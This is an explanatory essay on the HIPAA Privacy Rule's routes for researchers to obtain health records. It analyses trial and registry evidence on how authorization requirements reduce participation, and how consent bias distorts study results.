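# Does privacy regulation suppress AI safety research? The evidence from HIPAA

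## What the HIPAA Privacy Rule requires of researchers

The HIPAA Privacy Rule is a US federal regulation on the use and disclosure of health information that identifies a person. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote it under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the firms that process their bills, and most of them have had to comply since April 2003. It mainly covers ordinary medical care and payment, but it also sets the conditions under which researchers may receive medical records.

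Researchers have objected to the Privacy Rule since its first draft because they say it stops studies that would help the patients whose privacy it protects. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, largely agreed. It concluded in *Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Nass, Levit and Gostin, 2009) that the rule, as institutions were then applying it, "impedes important health research" and protects privacy less well than it should. HHS takes the opposite position in *Research Uses and Disclosures*: "We do not believe that the Privacy Rule will hinder medical research." It expects patients to be more willing to take part in studies when they know their information is safe. The same dispute now surrounds research on the safety and fairness of AI systems. Some of that research needs personal data, and American health research has the longest record to learn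 from.

A privacy rule affects scientific findings indirectly. The rule sets conditions, a hospital's lawyers and review board interpret them to decide which records a researcher gets, and those records determine how far the results can be trusted. A claim that a rule suppressed good research has to hold at each of these steps. A hospital may, for instance, refuse a request that the law would have let it grant. This is a form of institutional over-caution, which is any refusal, delay or extra condition that an institution imposes beyond what the law requires. A chilling effect occurs when people delay, change, abandon or never propose lawful research because of a rule or out of fear of it. Where a study needs patients' permission, the consent rate is the share of people asked who agree to the use of their data. Consent bias is the error that arises because people who agree differ from people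 who do not. A low consent rate does not necessarily cause consent bias, because if those who refuse resemble those who agree, the study is smaller but its answer is still about right.

### From the 1996 statute to the 2003 rule

Congress passed HIPAA to make health care more efficient and to help people keep their insurance when they changed jobs. Privacy was a secondary concern, which arose because the act pushed the industry towards standard electronic transactions and Congress recognised that electronic records would be easier to expose. Congress still wanted researchers to have access to records. Nass and colleagues recount that two House reports on the bill named the transfer of records from a health plan to a research organisation as an appropriate use.

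In HIPAA, Congress gave itself three years to write detailed privacy standards and directed HHS to issue regulations if it did not. Eight bills came up in the 1999 session alone, but none passed. HHS published a proposal in November 1999, received more than 50,000 comments, and issued a rule in December 2000. Insurers and providers objected that they would need a patient's permission for routine business. Some warned that a pharmacist could not fill a prescription until the customer came in to sign a consent form. HHS reopened the rule in March 2002, received another 24,000 comments, and issued the final version that August. The compliance date was 14 April 2003, with a further year for small health plans.

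HHS considered and rejected two simpler designs for research. One was to leave research out of the rule, but a 1999 report by Congress's audit office had found that review boards tended to give confidentiality less attention than other risks. The other was to require signed permission for every research use, which would have made many projects nearly impossible. HHS wanted to regulate researchers directly but had no authority to do so, so it regulated them only indirectly, through rules for the holders of the records.

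The Privacy Rule applies to covered entities, meaning health plans, health care clearinghouses, and health care providers that send health information electronically in the normal course of their work. Medicare and Medicaid count as plans. Identifiable information about someone's health, care or payment for care is protected health information (PHI) when a covered entity creates or receives it. The same information held by an employer or a software company usually falls outside the rule, unless the company is handling it for a covered entity under contract.

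Researchers are not covered entities merely because they do research. A researcher who works for a hospital has to follow the hospital's privacy policies, while one at a separate university is affected by the rule only when asking the hospital for records. A university that owns a hospital can declare itself a "hybrid entity", in which case only the hospital has to comply. The rule also stops applying to records once a hospital has lawfully sent them to an outsider, whose obligations are then mostly the promises made to get them. Nass and colleagues contrast this with Ontario's health privacy act, which also places duties on whoever receives the records.

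HHS amended the rule again in November 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027 and the purpose as care coordination and patient engagement. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, and sharing with social services. HHS's page on the research provisions, last reviewed on 2 December 2026, still describes the routes below.

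### The lawful routes, tried on 5,000 charts

Suppose a university epidemiologist wants to know whether patients over 65 who leave hospital on a certain blood thinner come back with serious bleeding within thirty days. One hospital holds 5,000 relevant charts. The study needs each patient's age, drug orders, laboratory results, and dates of discharge and return. The epidemiologist does not work for the hospital.

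The hospital can let the epidemiologist look at patient records before there is a study. Under the provision for reviews preparatory to research, the epidemiologist states, in writing or aloud, that the purpose is only to prepare a protocol, that the PHI is necessary for it, and that none of it will leave the hospital. No review board has to approve. HHS also accepts remote access if the safeguards are reasonable. The epidemiologist comes away with a count of eligible charts and a study plan, but no list of names. Under HHS guidance as of 2009, according to Nass and colleagues, the hospital's own staff could contact the patients they had found this way, but an outside researcher first needed a board's permission.

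#### Signed authorization

By default, the rule requires researchers to get a signed authorization from each patient. The authorization must describe, in plain language, the information, the purpose of its use and the patient's right to revoke permission. It covers only where the information goes and why, whereas informed consent covers the risks and benefits of taking part in a study. Researchers may put the two in one document. An authorization need not expire, and it may cover future research if it describes that research well enough for the patient to reasonably expect the later use. HHS still did not allow authorizations for future research in 2009.

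Authorization leaves each chart intact but excludes the charts of patients who don't give it. The hospital or the epidemiologist must trace and write to 5,000 elderly people, some of whom have moved or died. At an assumed fifteen minutes each, this takes 1,250 hours. At an assumed consent rate of 60 percent, the study loses 2,000 charts. Patients who bled may be among those missing because they were too ill to answer the letter.

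Under a separate provision, the hospital may release the records of patients who have died if the researcher states that the research concerns only the dead and needs the information, and provides proof of death if the hospital asks for it. Next of kin do not have to authorize the release. This would give the researcher access to some of the 5,000 charts, though a study of those alone would provide little information about patients who survived.

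#### Waiver of authorization

A waiver keeps all 5,000 charts in the study, identifiers included. The decision belongs to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, or to a Privacy Board, which has the narrower job of ruling on the use of PHI. The study must meet three criteria:

1. The use of PHI involves no more than minimal risk to privacy. At the least, this takes an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, an adequate plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances against reuse or onward disclosure.
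2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the PHI.

The epidemiologist has a fair case for a waiver. Encrypting the files and setting a date to destroy them meets the first criterion. The difficulty of finding 5,000 former patients, and the bias if only the healthy reply, meet the second. The third is harder to meet if the epidemiologist wants only ages, drugs and dates, and easier if the study has to match names against a death register. How hard waivers are to get in practice depends on how boards interpret "practicably", which HHS guidance had not defined when Nass and colleagues wrote.

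None of the three criteria depends on what the study might discover. The December 2000 rule required the privacy risk to be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. HHS deleted that test in 2002 as a duplicate of other protections. Nass and colleagues thought HHS might have done better to keep it and drop the tests of practicability. Under the current rule, a board can correctly reject a valuable study because writing to the patients was feasible.

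A waiver also creates work after approval. Patients have a right to a list of certain disclosures of their PHI over the previous six years, including disclosures made under a waiver. For studies of at least 50 records, the hospital may instead list the research protocols that might have included the patient. Few patients ask for this information. Two-thirds of the privacy officers who answered surveys by the American Health Information Management Association had received no requests at all. Nass and colleagues judged that the duty placed a heavy burden on research and did little for privacy.

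#### Limited data set

HHS created the limited data set in the 2002 revision, after researchers argued that fully de-identified records were useless for many studies. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers and medical record numbers, but may leave in city, state, ZIP code and dates. Instead of getting a board's approval, the researcher signs a data use agreement, promising to use the data only as agreed, safeguard them, report any misuse, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact any of the patients.

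A limited data set is close to ideal for the blood-thinner study because it keeps all 5,000 charts and the dates needed to measure the thirty-day interval. Without the hospital's help, though, the epidemiologist cannot go back to a chart to check whether "bleeding" meant a haemorrhage or a nosebleed. Patients who bled and went to a different hospital are also hard to trace. The rule lets a limited data set carry a code in place of a name, which could be used to match two hospitals' files, but only if both hospitals generate the same code for the same person. Nass and colleagues reported that such linking remained difficult.

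*Do Race, Insurance Status, and Income Factors Impact Pathologic Fracture Presentation* (2025) uses the HCUP databases, a large US government collection of hospital records that are limited data sets. According to its ethics statement, HIPAA requires no IRB review for their use. Limited data sets can support research on differences between social groups because hospitals do not have to remove race from them.

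#### De-identification

The rule does not cover de-identified data, and a hospital may give them to anyone. There are two ways to produce them. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, which Harvard Medical School's *Introduction to Clinical Data* lists. Epidemiologists don't need most of them: names, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, record, account, health-plan and licence numbers, vehicle and device serial numbers, web and IP addresses, fingerprints and voice prints, and photographs of the face. Removing the other three makes the data less useful for research: places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where enough people live there; every element of a date except the year, along with exact ages over 89; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

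In the blood-thinner study, a discharge on 3 March and a return on 19 March would both be recorded only as the same year, so the researchers could not measure the outcome. The hospital could calculate the interval before it strips the dates, since a count of days is not a date, but someone has to do that work, and the epidemiologist has to know in advance which intervals matter. A study of old people also could not distinguish patients of 91 and 97 by age.

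Hamilton, Clause and colleagues (2004), in *Conforming to HIPAA regulations and compilation of research data*, measured how much information the safe harbor method removes from real records. They drew a limited data set from one health system's pharmacy, administrative and financial files, covering 4,738 discharges in 2000 and containing 810,456 unique data elements. Applying the safe harbor method to the same file left 562,171 elements, about 31 percent fewer, although it removed only 16 discharges. The losses included time between episodes of care and ages over 89, which the researchers identified as information that investigators especially want.

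The 31 percent is a count of equally weighted items from a single health system. Some of the shrinkage may come from combining four linked tables into one. The figure does not mean that 31 percent of research questions became unanswerable. A study of which drugs doctors prescribe together might lose nothing, but the blood-thinner study would lose its outcome.

De-identification affects free text differently, because it can make relevant cases harder to find. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, searched 539 clinical notes for signs that a patient had unstable housing. The researchers repeated the test on two de-identified versions of the notes, one with the dates shifted or masked and one with the true dates left in. On both, GPT-4 missed more of the real cases (lower recall), but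 the cases it flagged were more often correct (higher precision). This is plausible because a string of addresses and dates is itself evidence of unstable housing.

The other method is expert determination, in which a statistician or someone with similar training certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. An expert might let the epidemiologist keep more detail about timing than safe harbor allows if other information is made less precise. This method requires the expert's time, and its result is less predictable.

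Safe harbor's removals give patients real but incomplete protection. Nass and colleagues cite a 1997 exercise that identified the names and addresses of 97 percent of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from birth date and full postal code, both of which safe harbor removes. They also cite the study of the 4,738 discharges as evidence that combinations of diagnosis and medication alone could re-identify patients with fair accuracy. Hamilton and colleagues themselves described the protection as reasonable.

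The routes differ in who has to agree and in what reaches the epidemiologist:

| Route | Who has to agree | Exact dates of care | Names and record numbers | Patient can ask for a list of such disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory review | Hospital, on the researcher's word | Visible, may not leave | Visible, may not leave | Yes |
| Signed authorization | Each patient | Yes | Yes | No |
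| Records of the dead | Hospital, on the researcher's word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiver | IRB or Privacy Board | Yes, if the board agrees | Yes, if the board agrees | Yes |
| Limited data set | Hospital and researcher, by contract | Yes | No | No |
| Safe harbor | Hospital alone | Year only | No | No |
| Expert determination | Expert and hospital | Depends on the expert | No | No |

The hospital must agree to the disclosure in every row, because the rule permits these disclosures but does not require them. A hospital can refuse to share data even with an epidemiologist who has a valid waiver.

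### The Common Rule and public health reporting

Many of the requirements that researchers attribute to HIPAA come from the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people and some privately funded research. The Common Rule is older than the Privacy Rule and mainly requires informed consent and review by an IRB. In 2003, a federally funded review of 5,000 identifiable charts had to satisfy both rules, though a later revision of the Common Rule reduced this duplication. A privately funded review might have had to satisfy only the Privacy Rule, and a federally funded survey by a university with no hospital might have had to satisfy only the Common Rule.

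The Privacy Rule and the Common Rule set different requirements. The Common Rule does not cover data whose subjects the investigator cannot readily identify. The Privacy Rule's standard is stricter, so a file without names but with admission dates could fall outside the Common Rule and still need a waiver or a data use agreement under HIPAA. IRBs that had never had to review such studies now had to rule on them. For preparatory work, the Common Rule was stricter. As Nass and colleagues described it in 2009, it required board review of activities that the Privacy Rule allowed on the researcher's assurance. Anyone who blames HIPAA for a delay in a federally funded study therefore has to show that the Common Rule would not have caused the same delay.

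A hospital may send named records to a public health authority for purposes such as tracking disease without patient authorization or a waiver, though it must include these disclosures in the list that patients can request. Whether a project counts as research depends on its purpose. The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A state health department that collects the bleeding cases to monitor a dangerous drug is doing public health work. If the epidemiologist collects the same cases to publish a general finding, that is research, and the routes above apply. If the hospital reviews all 5,000 charts to improve its own prescribing, the work counts as health care operations and needs no permission. Nass and colleagues called the line between research and practice "somewhat artificial" and asked HHS to clarify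 it, since a board that mistakes practice for research can demand a waiver that the law does not require.

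## How to measure the participants a privacy rule costs

A study loses participants to a privacy rule when people who would have taken part without the rule do not take part under it. Researchers can count everyone who took part, but they have to estimate how many more would have joined without the rule. They do this by comparing people who faced the rule with people who did not, and the estimate is good only if the two groups were similar to begin with.

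Which participants count as lost to a privacy rule depends on the study. Many people ignore a postal survey even without a privacy form, so only the people the form puts off count as losses. In a review of existing charts, a waiver of authorization would have let researchers use every chart, so everyone who does not agree counts as a loss, including people who never opened the letter asking for permission.

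Assigning the form at random is the most reliable way to get two similar groups, because then only the form or chance can explain a difference. Comparing one hospital before and after April 2003 gives weaker evidence because, although the hospital stays much the same, researchers often changed how they approached patients at the same time. Comparing states with and without a consent law is weaker still, since the states also differ in their patients, health plans and record-keepers. A consent rate with no comparison is the weakest evidence, because it shows how many people said yes but not why the others didn't.

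### Trials that assigned the form at random

In September 2005 Timothy Beebe and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic mailed a questionnaire about stomach and bowel symptoms to 6,939 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota. A randomly selected group also had to sign and return a one-page HIPAA authorization. The response rate was 55.0 percent without the form and 39.8 percent with it. These figures appear in *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, a chapter of the National Academies report by Nass and colleagues, though one passage in the chapter gives the lower figure as 38 percent. If half the residents received each version, chance alone would rarely shift the 15-point gap by more than two or three points.

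Most researchers who need medical records cannot test the effect of a HIPAA authorization by leaving it out, because the law requires it. Anne Dunlop of Emory University gave this reason for inventing a drug trial instead of using a real one, in Relias Media's *HIPAA can be a barrier to research participation*. For *The Impact of HIPAA Authorization on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* (2007), Dunlop, Graham and colleagues described a trial of a blood-pressure drug to 384 African American patients at four clinics and asked whether they would join. Of the patients who read only the consent form, 39 percent said yes, compared with 27 percent of those who also read a HIPAA authorization. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of agreeing were 0.56 times as high with the authorization. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.36 to 0.91, so the true effect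 could be large or quite small.

Dunlop's interviews suggest why the form put people off. According to Relias Media, nearly 40 percent of the group that read the authorization raised privacy concerns, against less than 3 percent of the other group. Some patients saw "Health Insurance" in the name of the act and worried that joining the study would affect their coverage. Fear of side effects was still the most common reason for declining. The trial was hypothetical, so the percentages may not match what patients would do in a real one, but both groups were asked the same question.

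Walling, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *Standard HIPAA Authorization Forms Decreased Response Rates for a Multi-site Pragmatic Trial*, tested the effect of the HIPAA authorization form in a real study by postponing it for some patients. They mailed 4,632 seriously ill patients of the University of California's health systems a questionnaire and a consent form written at a ten-year-old's reading level, with an offer of $30. A third of the patients, chosen at random, also got the university's standard three-page authorization, which was written at a twelfth-grade level and which the researchers could not reword. A panel of patients and caregivers had warned that some of its sentences would frighten people, such as one stating that privacy laws might no longer protect the information after its release. The team added a plain one-page explanation, but only 10.2 percent of these patients enrolled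 within three months, compared with 14.8 percent of the others.

However, only 9 of the 457 patients who enrolled without the form had signed an authorization giving access to their charts by three months, compared with 136 of the 158 who got it in the packet. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have read the charts of 8.8 percent of the patients who received the form at once and 0.3 percent of the rest. Postponing the form would give access to more charts than sending it at once only if about 60 percent of the 457 signed later. Walling and colleagues went on to seek those signatures in long telephone calls. Their trial is therefore good evidence that the form discourages people from answering a first letter, but weaker evidence of how many charts researchers lose in the end because of it.

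The three trials differ greatly in how many people took part, but the form reduced participation by a similar proportion in each: 28 percent in Beebe's trial and 31 percent in the other two. The agreement is partly luck, since Dunlop's confidence interval is so wide. Still, about three in ten is the best available estimate of the share of participants lost when researchers hand out an authorization form with the other study materials. The National Academies suggested that Beebe's short, simple form had probably limited the loss. California's three-page form led to about the same proportional loss, but the populations were too different to show whether the shorter form helped.

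These trials measure only the effect of the form, so they cannot show whether the Privacy Rule as a whole makes people trust research more, as HHS expected. Patients with and without the form all lived under the rule. If it had raised public trust, participation would have gone up in both groups, and the difference between them would not have changed.

### Before and after April 2003

After the HIPAA privacy rule took effect, consent fell by almost two-thirds at the University of Michigan's registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Before the rule, staff telephoned patients six months after their illness, asked for spoken consent and went straight on to the interview, and 96.4 percent of 1,221 patients agreed. Afterwards, staff mailed a form asking for permission to call, and 34.0 percent of 967 patients gave it. Armstrong, Kline-Rogers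 and colleagues (2005), in *Potential impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on data collection*, also put the extra cost of compliance at $8,704.50 in the first year and $4,558.50 in each later year.

The registry began asking for written permission and, at the same time, moved the request from a telephone call to a letter. It is easier to ignore a letter than to refuse a caller. If the form alone had lowered consent in Michigan as much as it did in the randomised trials, consent would have fallen from 96 percent to about 67 percent. The remaining 33-point drop was probably due more to the switch to letters than to patients' feelings about privacy. The rule is still responsible for some of that drop, since a spoken yes is not a signed authorization. But a review board can waive the signature, so a letter was not necessarily the only lawful way to ask.

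Wolf and Bennett (2005), in *Local perspective of the impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on research*, tracked recruitment at one veterans' clinic for a study of a way to explain a cancer-prevention trial. Before the rule, research assistants approached patients themselves. After it, the clinic decided that only hospital staff could make the first approach. Recruitment fell from 7.0 patients a week to 1.9, and the cost per recruit rose from $49 to $169. At the slower rate, the study would have needed 158 weeks to reach its target instead of 60.

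Later the clinic's desk staff began to introduce the study, and an assistant stood in view of patients. Recruitment went back up to 7.1 patients a week at $52 each. The National Academies report that it then slipped to 5.2 a week at $65 each, a quarter fewer patients than before the rule, at a third higher cost per patient.

These figures count recruits per week but not how many people staff asked, so they cannot give a consent rate. Multiplying hours per recruit by recruits per week gives about 29 hours of staff time a week before the rule and 27 after it, so the team worked almost as long to recruit about a quarter as many people. Recruitment recovered when the clinic changed who stood where, so most of the early fall was probably patients nobody had asked rather than patients who refused. One clinic is also limited evidence for a general claim. Recruitment also rose and fell with local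 policy in Roberta Ness's study of pregnant women in Pittsburgh.

### One state law and three consent rates

Minnesota had its own consent law for medical records before HIPAA took effect. McCarthy and colleagues (1999) needed records from a Minnesota health plan to study whether painkillers cause seizures. The plan's medical director wrote to 140 members. A second letter followed after six weeks, and a telephone call a month later. Of the 140, 26 (18.6 percent) agreed, 47 refused and 67 never answered. In states without such a law, providers could release records under the general permission members gave when they enrolled, and the researchers obtained 93 percent of the records they sought for the same study.

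With only 140 people, the Minnesota rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 25 percent, still far below 93. The 93 percent is the share of providers in other states who handed over the records. Nobody asked the patients there, so it doesn't show how many would have agreed. This is the right comparison for a chart study, which aims to get the charts, but it also counts against the Minnesota law any patient who never received the letter or ignored it.

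Other researchers got very different results under the same law. Yawn and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of requiring patient authorization*, studied 15,997 patients of a Minnesota medical centre that asked for permission at registration, and found that 90.6 percent agreed and 3.6 percent refused. Jacobsen and colleagues (1999) studied 2,463 patients who received the request by post, with up to three reminders. Only about 3 percent refused, and the consent rate was nearly 97 percent because Minnesota law let a hospital treat silence as permission. Mayo Clinic (2014) still wrote to patients twice, and told them in the second letter what the law allows if they did not reply to it.

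The way of counting explains only part of the gap. If McCarthy's team could have counted the 67 members who didn't reply as agreeing, the rate would have been 66 percent, well below 97. A third of the members refused outright, about ten times the share who refused a clinic or hospital. McCarthy's members were answering an insurer's letter about one particular study by outside researchers, while Yawn's patients were answering a general question at the front desk where they had come for care. An argument that 18.6 percent shows the effect of a consent law should also explain the 90.6 percent.

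### Why opt-in consent rates run from 19 to 99 percent

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, gathered 15 studies in which researchers asked people for permission to reuse their health records. In 13 of them only an active yes counted. Together these opt-in studies approached 72,418 people, and 84 percent agreed. This seems to contradict the steep losses at Michigan and in McCarthy's study, which is itself one of the 13.

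The 84 percent is a weighted average, and three very large studies supply 83 percent of the people in it. One is Yawn's study, and another is a register of New Zealand breast cancer patients, whose doctors asked them in person at their first hospital visit. The largest, with 33,344 children, is an American vaccination survey that asked parents for access to records at the end of a telephone interview. Its 85 percent agreement rate excludes parents who hung up before that question. In the other ten studies combined, 66 percent of people agreed, and the median rate of all 13 studies is also 66 percent. That is a better estimate than 84 percent for a new study, though the individual rates range from 18.6 to 99 percent.

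How researchers asked patients to take part accounts for much of the range in agreement rates. The rate was 85.5 percent when they asked in speech, 90.3 percent when they put the question on an intake form, and 56.5 percent when they asked by post. The 29-point difference between speech and post is close to the 33 points that the trials leave unexplained at Michigan. The match is only rough because nobody assigned the method at random, and researchers who can speak to patients usually work where the patients are being treated.

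Reminders seem to help a little. De Man and colleagues report 75.5 percent for postal studies that sent reminders and 52.9 percent for those that did not. However, the counts they list for each study add up to 61 percent with reminders, so the gain is closer to eight points than 23.

Consent rates also depend on who asks. A British study of men with prostate cancer sent its request by post through their own general practitioners, with one reminder, and 92.7 percent agreed. McCarthy's team also used the post, with more reminders, and 18.6 percent agreed. But the men with cancer may have cared more about the research. More people agreed to requests for general permission (90 percent) than to requests tied to one study (79 percent), but the general requests were also more likely to come from a hospital during a visit.

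The wording of a consent form can by itself lower the response rate. *Do characteristics of HIPAA consent forms affect the response rate* (2007) compared the forms of 16 Massachusetts hospitals. Patients were less likely to return a form that asked for their Social Security number or did not make clear which hospital had sent it. The Privacy Rule does not require an authorization to have either of these features.

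Whether a rule treats silence as consent can matter more than all of these. In Australia, Berry and colleagues (2012) asked new mothers for permission to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned 564 mothers to opt-in and 565 to opt-out. Only 120 of the opt-in mothers, or 21 percent, wrote back to agree. In the opt-out group 25 wrote back to refuse, which left 96 percent in the study. Most mothers in both groups did nothing. Trevena and colleagues (2006), also in Australia, randomised how they recruited a doctor's patients and found a smaller gap, with 47 percent taking part under opt-in and 67 percent under opt-out.

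Some patients opt out when given the chance. *Ethical issues in implementation research* (Hutton, Eccles and Grimshaw, 2008) describes an English diabetes trial in which one ethics committee insisted on an opt-out letter, and 477 of 4,577 patients (10.4 percent) withdrew. It also mentions a study that spent a quarter of its funds on getting consent and reached only 50 percent participation.

### What the lost participants do to the results

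Losing participants makes a study's estimates less precise. Researchers usually express precision as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. When a share *p* of *n* people report a symptom, the interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Because *n* is under a square root, the confidence interval widens more slowly than the sample shrinks. If 1,000 letters were sent at the response rates of Beebe's trial, 550 people would answer without the form and 398 with it. For a symptom that 20 percent of people have, the interval would be plus or minus 3.3 percentage points without the form and 3.9 with it. The ratio of the widths is √(55.0/39.8) = 1.18, so the form makes the interval 18 percent wider. Getting 550 answers with the form would take about 1,382 letters, or 38 percent more.

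The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Without the requirement | With it | Interval wider by | Extra invitations to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beebe's 2007 trial | 55.0% | 39.8% | 18% | 38% |
| Dunlop and colleagues | 39% | 27% | 20% | 44% |
| Walling and colleagues | 14.8% | 10.2% | 20% | 45% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 96.4% | 34.0% | 68% | 184% |
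| McCarthy's Minnesota study | 93% | 18.6% | 124% | 400% |

For a survey of the general public, the first three rows are a matter of money, because researchers can contact more addresses. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) authorization and survey nonresponse bias* (Beebe, Ziegenfuss and colleagues, 2011) advises researchers to weigh the form's effect on precision against their budget and the burden on respondents. A registry can only recruit patients who have the condition it tracks. Michigan had already approached every eligible patient, and about 329 of the 967 agreed. At the same rate of agreement, it would have needed about 3,460 eligible patients to match the 1,177 or so who agreed before the change.

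Wider intervals also make real effects easier to miss. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size. That chance falls to about 66 percent if the sample shrinks as it did in Beebe's trial, and to about 38 percent if it shrinks as it did at Michigan.

As a study loses participants, it first loses the ability to measure rare outcomes, because the number of cases limits what it can learn about them. Suppose 30 percent of the epidemiologist's 5,000 patients on a blood thinner report bruising. With all 5,000 charts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28.7 to 31.3 percent. At Michigan's consent rate of 34 percent, 1,700 charts remain and the interval runs from 27.8 to 32.2 percent, which is still usable. Now suppose one patient in 1,000 has a bleed in the brain. The full set should contain about five cases, and the chance that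 it contains none is under 1 percent. The 1,700 charts should contain one or two, and the chance of none is about 18 percent, in which case the epidemiologist could report in good faith that the drug had caused no bleeds in the brain.

Estimates for small groups of patients become less precise for the same reason. If 5 percent of the 5,000 belong to a particular ethnic minority, the full set includes 250 of them, and the estimate of their bruising rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With 34 percent consent, there are 85, and the margin is about 10 points. An 8-point gap between the minority and everyone else would be distinguishable from chance with 250 patients but might not be with 85.

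All of these figures depend on the assumption that people who agree are like people who do not. If they differ, the estimate is biased, and sending more letters narrows the interval without removing the bias.

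## How to test whether people who consent differ from those who do not

The size of consent bias follows from a short formula. Suppose researchers want the average of some outcome across everyone eligible for a study, such as the share who die in hospital. A fraction *r* of those people consent, and their average is *C*. Everyone else, whether they refused, ignored the request or never received it, has an average of *D*, which the researchers usually cannot see. The true average *T* for the whole group is

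*T* = *rC* + (1 − *r*)*D*

The researchers report *C*, so their error is

*C* − *T* = *C* − *rC* − (1 − *r*)*D* = (1 − *r*)(*C* − *D*)

In words, the error equals the share of people who did not consent, multiplied by the difference between consenters and non-consenters.

A fall in the consent rate can therefore bias results much more, even if consenters and non-consenters differ no more than before. At the Michigan heart registry, 3.6 percent of patients did not consent before April 2003, so a 10-point difference between the two groups would have moved the result by 0.4 points. Afterwards 66 percent did not consent, and the same difference would have moved it by 6.6 points. The difference itself may also change. The few who do not consent when nearly everyone else does may be unusual, but when patients have to post a form back, the non-consenters include many ordinary patients who never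 got round to it.

### Deaths in the Canadian stroke registry

Jack Tu and colleagues (2004) found a large consent bias in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network, a database of stroke patients at hospitals across Canada. About half of the eligible patients enrolled. About 7 percent of those who enrolled died in hospital, compared with 22 percent of those who did not. (The National Academies chapter calls these figures "discharge rates", but they must be death rates, because it also reports that enrolled patients were more likely to leave hospital alive.) An estimate based only on enrolled patients would therefore be off by 0.5 × (7 − 22) = −7.5 points, giving an in-hospital death rate of 7 percent when the true rate is about 14.5 percent.

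Feelings about privacy probably explain little of this bias. Staff found it hard to approach critically ill patients and their families during a stroke, and many patients were too impaired to consent or refuse. The bias appeared at hospitals with high participation as well as those with low participation. The registry later stopped asking for consent and collected de-identified data on everyone, so it had to give up its follow-up interviews.

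A consent rate can hide this kind of loss if it counts only the people staff managed to ask. In one British stroke register reviewed by de Man and colleagues, 99 percent of the patients approached agreed, but that figure excludes patients whom nobody approached.

### Why a larger sample does not help

The formula does not include the number of people in the study. If the stroke registry enrolled 1,000 patients, its 95 percent confidence interval would be 7 percent plus or minus 1.6 points. With 100,000 patients and the same participation rate, it would be 7 percent plus or minus 0.16 points. Both intervals exclude 14.5 percent, and the narrower one would make the registry's users more confident in the wrong answer.

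The Harvard statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error in a form that separates the quality of a sample from its size:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies from person to person. The remaining term, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The equation is exact for any sample, random or not, provided the recorded values are correct.

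In the stroke registry, *f* is one half, so the middle term equals 1. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, and 14.5 percent of patients died, so *σ* is 0.35. An error of −7.5 points then means that *ρ* is about −0.21. This corresponds to enrolment rates of about 24 percent among the patients who died and 54 percent among the survivors.

A random sample also has some correlation by chance, but its typical size is about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. In a large population it is tiny, which is why a survey of a thousand people can describe a whole country. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing pushes *ρ* towards zero as the population grows. Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, meaning the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

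effective size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

For the stroke registry this comes to about 22 patients. A registry holding half of a country's stroke patients would estimate hospital deaths about as well as a random sample of that size.

Much smaller correlations also matter when the sample is a small part of a large population. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

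Covering most of the population helps, because the term √((1 − *f*)/*f*) shrinks as *f* approaches 1. Meng compared a file covering 80 percent of a population with a 1 percent random survey that had a 60 percent response rate. The file gives the better estimate unless its *ρ* is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50 percent coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times.

In a chart study, a small complete sample can give a better estimate than a large voluntary one. If a review board waived authorization for 500 stroke charts drawn at random, the estimated hospital death rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, less than half the error of the registry.

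Researchers cannot calculate *ρ* from their own sample, because everyone in it took part, so they need the true answer from another source. For Covid-19 vaccination, that source was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) used those counts to measure the error of very large surveys. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

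### Who consents

Studies of acutely ill patients tend to find that the sickest are missing from the group who consent. In *Bias from requiring explicit consent from all participants in observational research*, Al-Shahi, Vousden and Warlow (2005) followed adults in Scotland with malformed blood vessels in the brain. An ethics board let them collect data on patients who had not consented, so they could compare the two groups. Patients who consented were less likely to have had a brain haemorrhage or to be dependent on others when diagnosed. In later years they were less likely to die and more likely to have had treatment for the malformation. A researcher with only the consenters' records would have underestimated how dangerous the condition is.

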